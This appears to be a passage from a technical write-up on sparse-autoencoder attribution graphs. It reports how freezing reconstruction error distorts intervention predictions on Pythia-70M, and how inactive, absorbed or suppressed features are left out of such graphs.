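Li put each graph's predicted features into layer 4 of Pythia-70M, kept the reconstruction error from before the intervention, and ran the remaining layers. Li then compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the right verb with the change the intervention actually caused. The table gives the average difference between the two over 4,893 interventions with a noticeable effect.

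| What the test put into the model | Average mistake (logits) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary graph's features, old error | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Exact new features, old error | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's features, old error | 0.285 |

In the third row, the prediction was worse than assuming that the intervention did nothing, even though the features were exact. In a check on separate prompts, Li also updated the error, and the exact features then reproduced the true effect to within rounding, so the frozen error was responsible for the poor prediction.

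In the three-direction example, the correct new features are $5v_1 + 1.9v_3$ and the old error is $1.9v_3$, so together they give $5v_1 + 3.8v_3$, which counts $v_3$ twice and leaves out $v_2$. The ordinary graph wrongly predicts $5v_1 + 1.85v_2$ for the features, but adding the same old error gives exactly the right activation, because the mistake in the features cancels the mistake of keeping the old error.

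In the real TopK SAEs, the features that entered or left the active set contributed a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the whole change in the model's activation. The reconstruction error changed in the opposite direction and cancelled the excess. Li proves that some of this is unavoidable when one feature replaces another. The features' part of the change is then about as large as the cutoff times the distance between the two features' directions, however small the intervention.

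The problem gets worse over several layers. Li predicted the effect of an intervention two layers later by passing the change through the features of the SAE in between. The relative error was 0.884 with the ordinary graph's features and 0.996 with exact ones. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. Passing the predicted activation change through both layers without the middle SAE gave an error of 0.053. A chain of correct features can therefore lose nearly all the information about an intervention if it leaves out how the error changes.

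This is a serious problem for treating an error node as one more cause with a fixed size. The features and the error come from the same activation, so when the SAE shifts part of that activation from one to the other, both change. Li and Subramani also froze the errors when they removed features from Gemma 2 2B, which may have distorted their estimates of how necessary those features are.

Li tested only residual-stream SAEs, so it is less clear how much this affects graphs built from transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues use features with thresholds, whose activations also jump when they become active, and their error nodes have no incoming edges, so a graph can't predict any change in them. But a transcoder replaces only the MLP output, and the residual stream carries the rest of the signal past it unchanged, which should limit the damage.

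### Inactive features that matter

A list of active features can also leave out features that are important because they are inactive. Some inactive features fall just below the activation cutoff. Li trained several SAEs on the same layers from different random seeds and translated the attribution graph of one into the features of another. The translation reproduced 85% of the original graph, measured by squared edge weights, when all of the second SAE's features were available, but 47% when only the active ones were. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that difference, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Which features appear in a graph therefore depends partly on the random seed, and a feature just below the cutoff in one SAE may appear in another's graph.

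Other features don't activate when they should because a more specific feature activates instead, a problem called absorption. Shi and colleagues describe an example that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. One feature activates on words that begin with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word also carries the first-letter information. Removing the "short" feature lowered the score of the correct letter by more than 6 logits relative to the other letters, while removing any other feature changed it by no more than 0.5.

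Absorption can shorten the circuit for a single prompt, because one feature represents what would otherwise take two. Over many prompts it makes the circuit longer. A circuit for naming a word's first letter needs the general first-letter feature, plus a separate feature for every word on which the general one fails to activate. Chanin and colleagues found absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Researchers make these same changes to reduce error and shorten graphs.

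The hardest case is a feature that the model suppresses. Suppose a chat model has "can't answer" features that are active by default and make it say it doesn't know. When it recognises a famous name, it answers only because other features suppress the "can't answer" features.

In a graph, a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. If the default input to a "can't answer" feature is +3 and recognising the name contributes −4, the total is −1 and the feature stays inactive. The graph includes only active features, so it omits both this feature and the −4 edge. A reader therefore can't tell from the graph that removing the name features from the model would raise the total to +3 and could change the answer to "I don't know". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution in general handles inhibition poorly.

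An accurate dictionary would not reveal the suppressed feature, because that feature contributes nothing to the activation. Its absence creates no reconstruction error and lowers neither the replacement score nor the completeness score, so a graph could have no error nodes and still leave out the reason the model answered.

Comparing two prompts can reveal such features. If the second prompt contains an invented name, the "can't answer" features become active, and a method that scores the difference between the prompts, as Marks and colleagues did for singular and plural subjects, will score them. But the researcher has to think of the right comparison first. Li's margin graph doesn't require a second prompt, because it predicts a score for every feature, active or not. For the public Pythia-70M SAEs, that means tracking 32,768 features at each position instead of 16.
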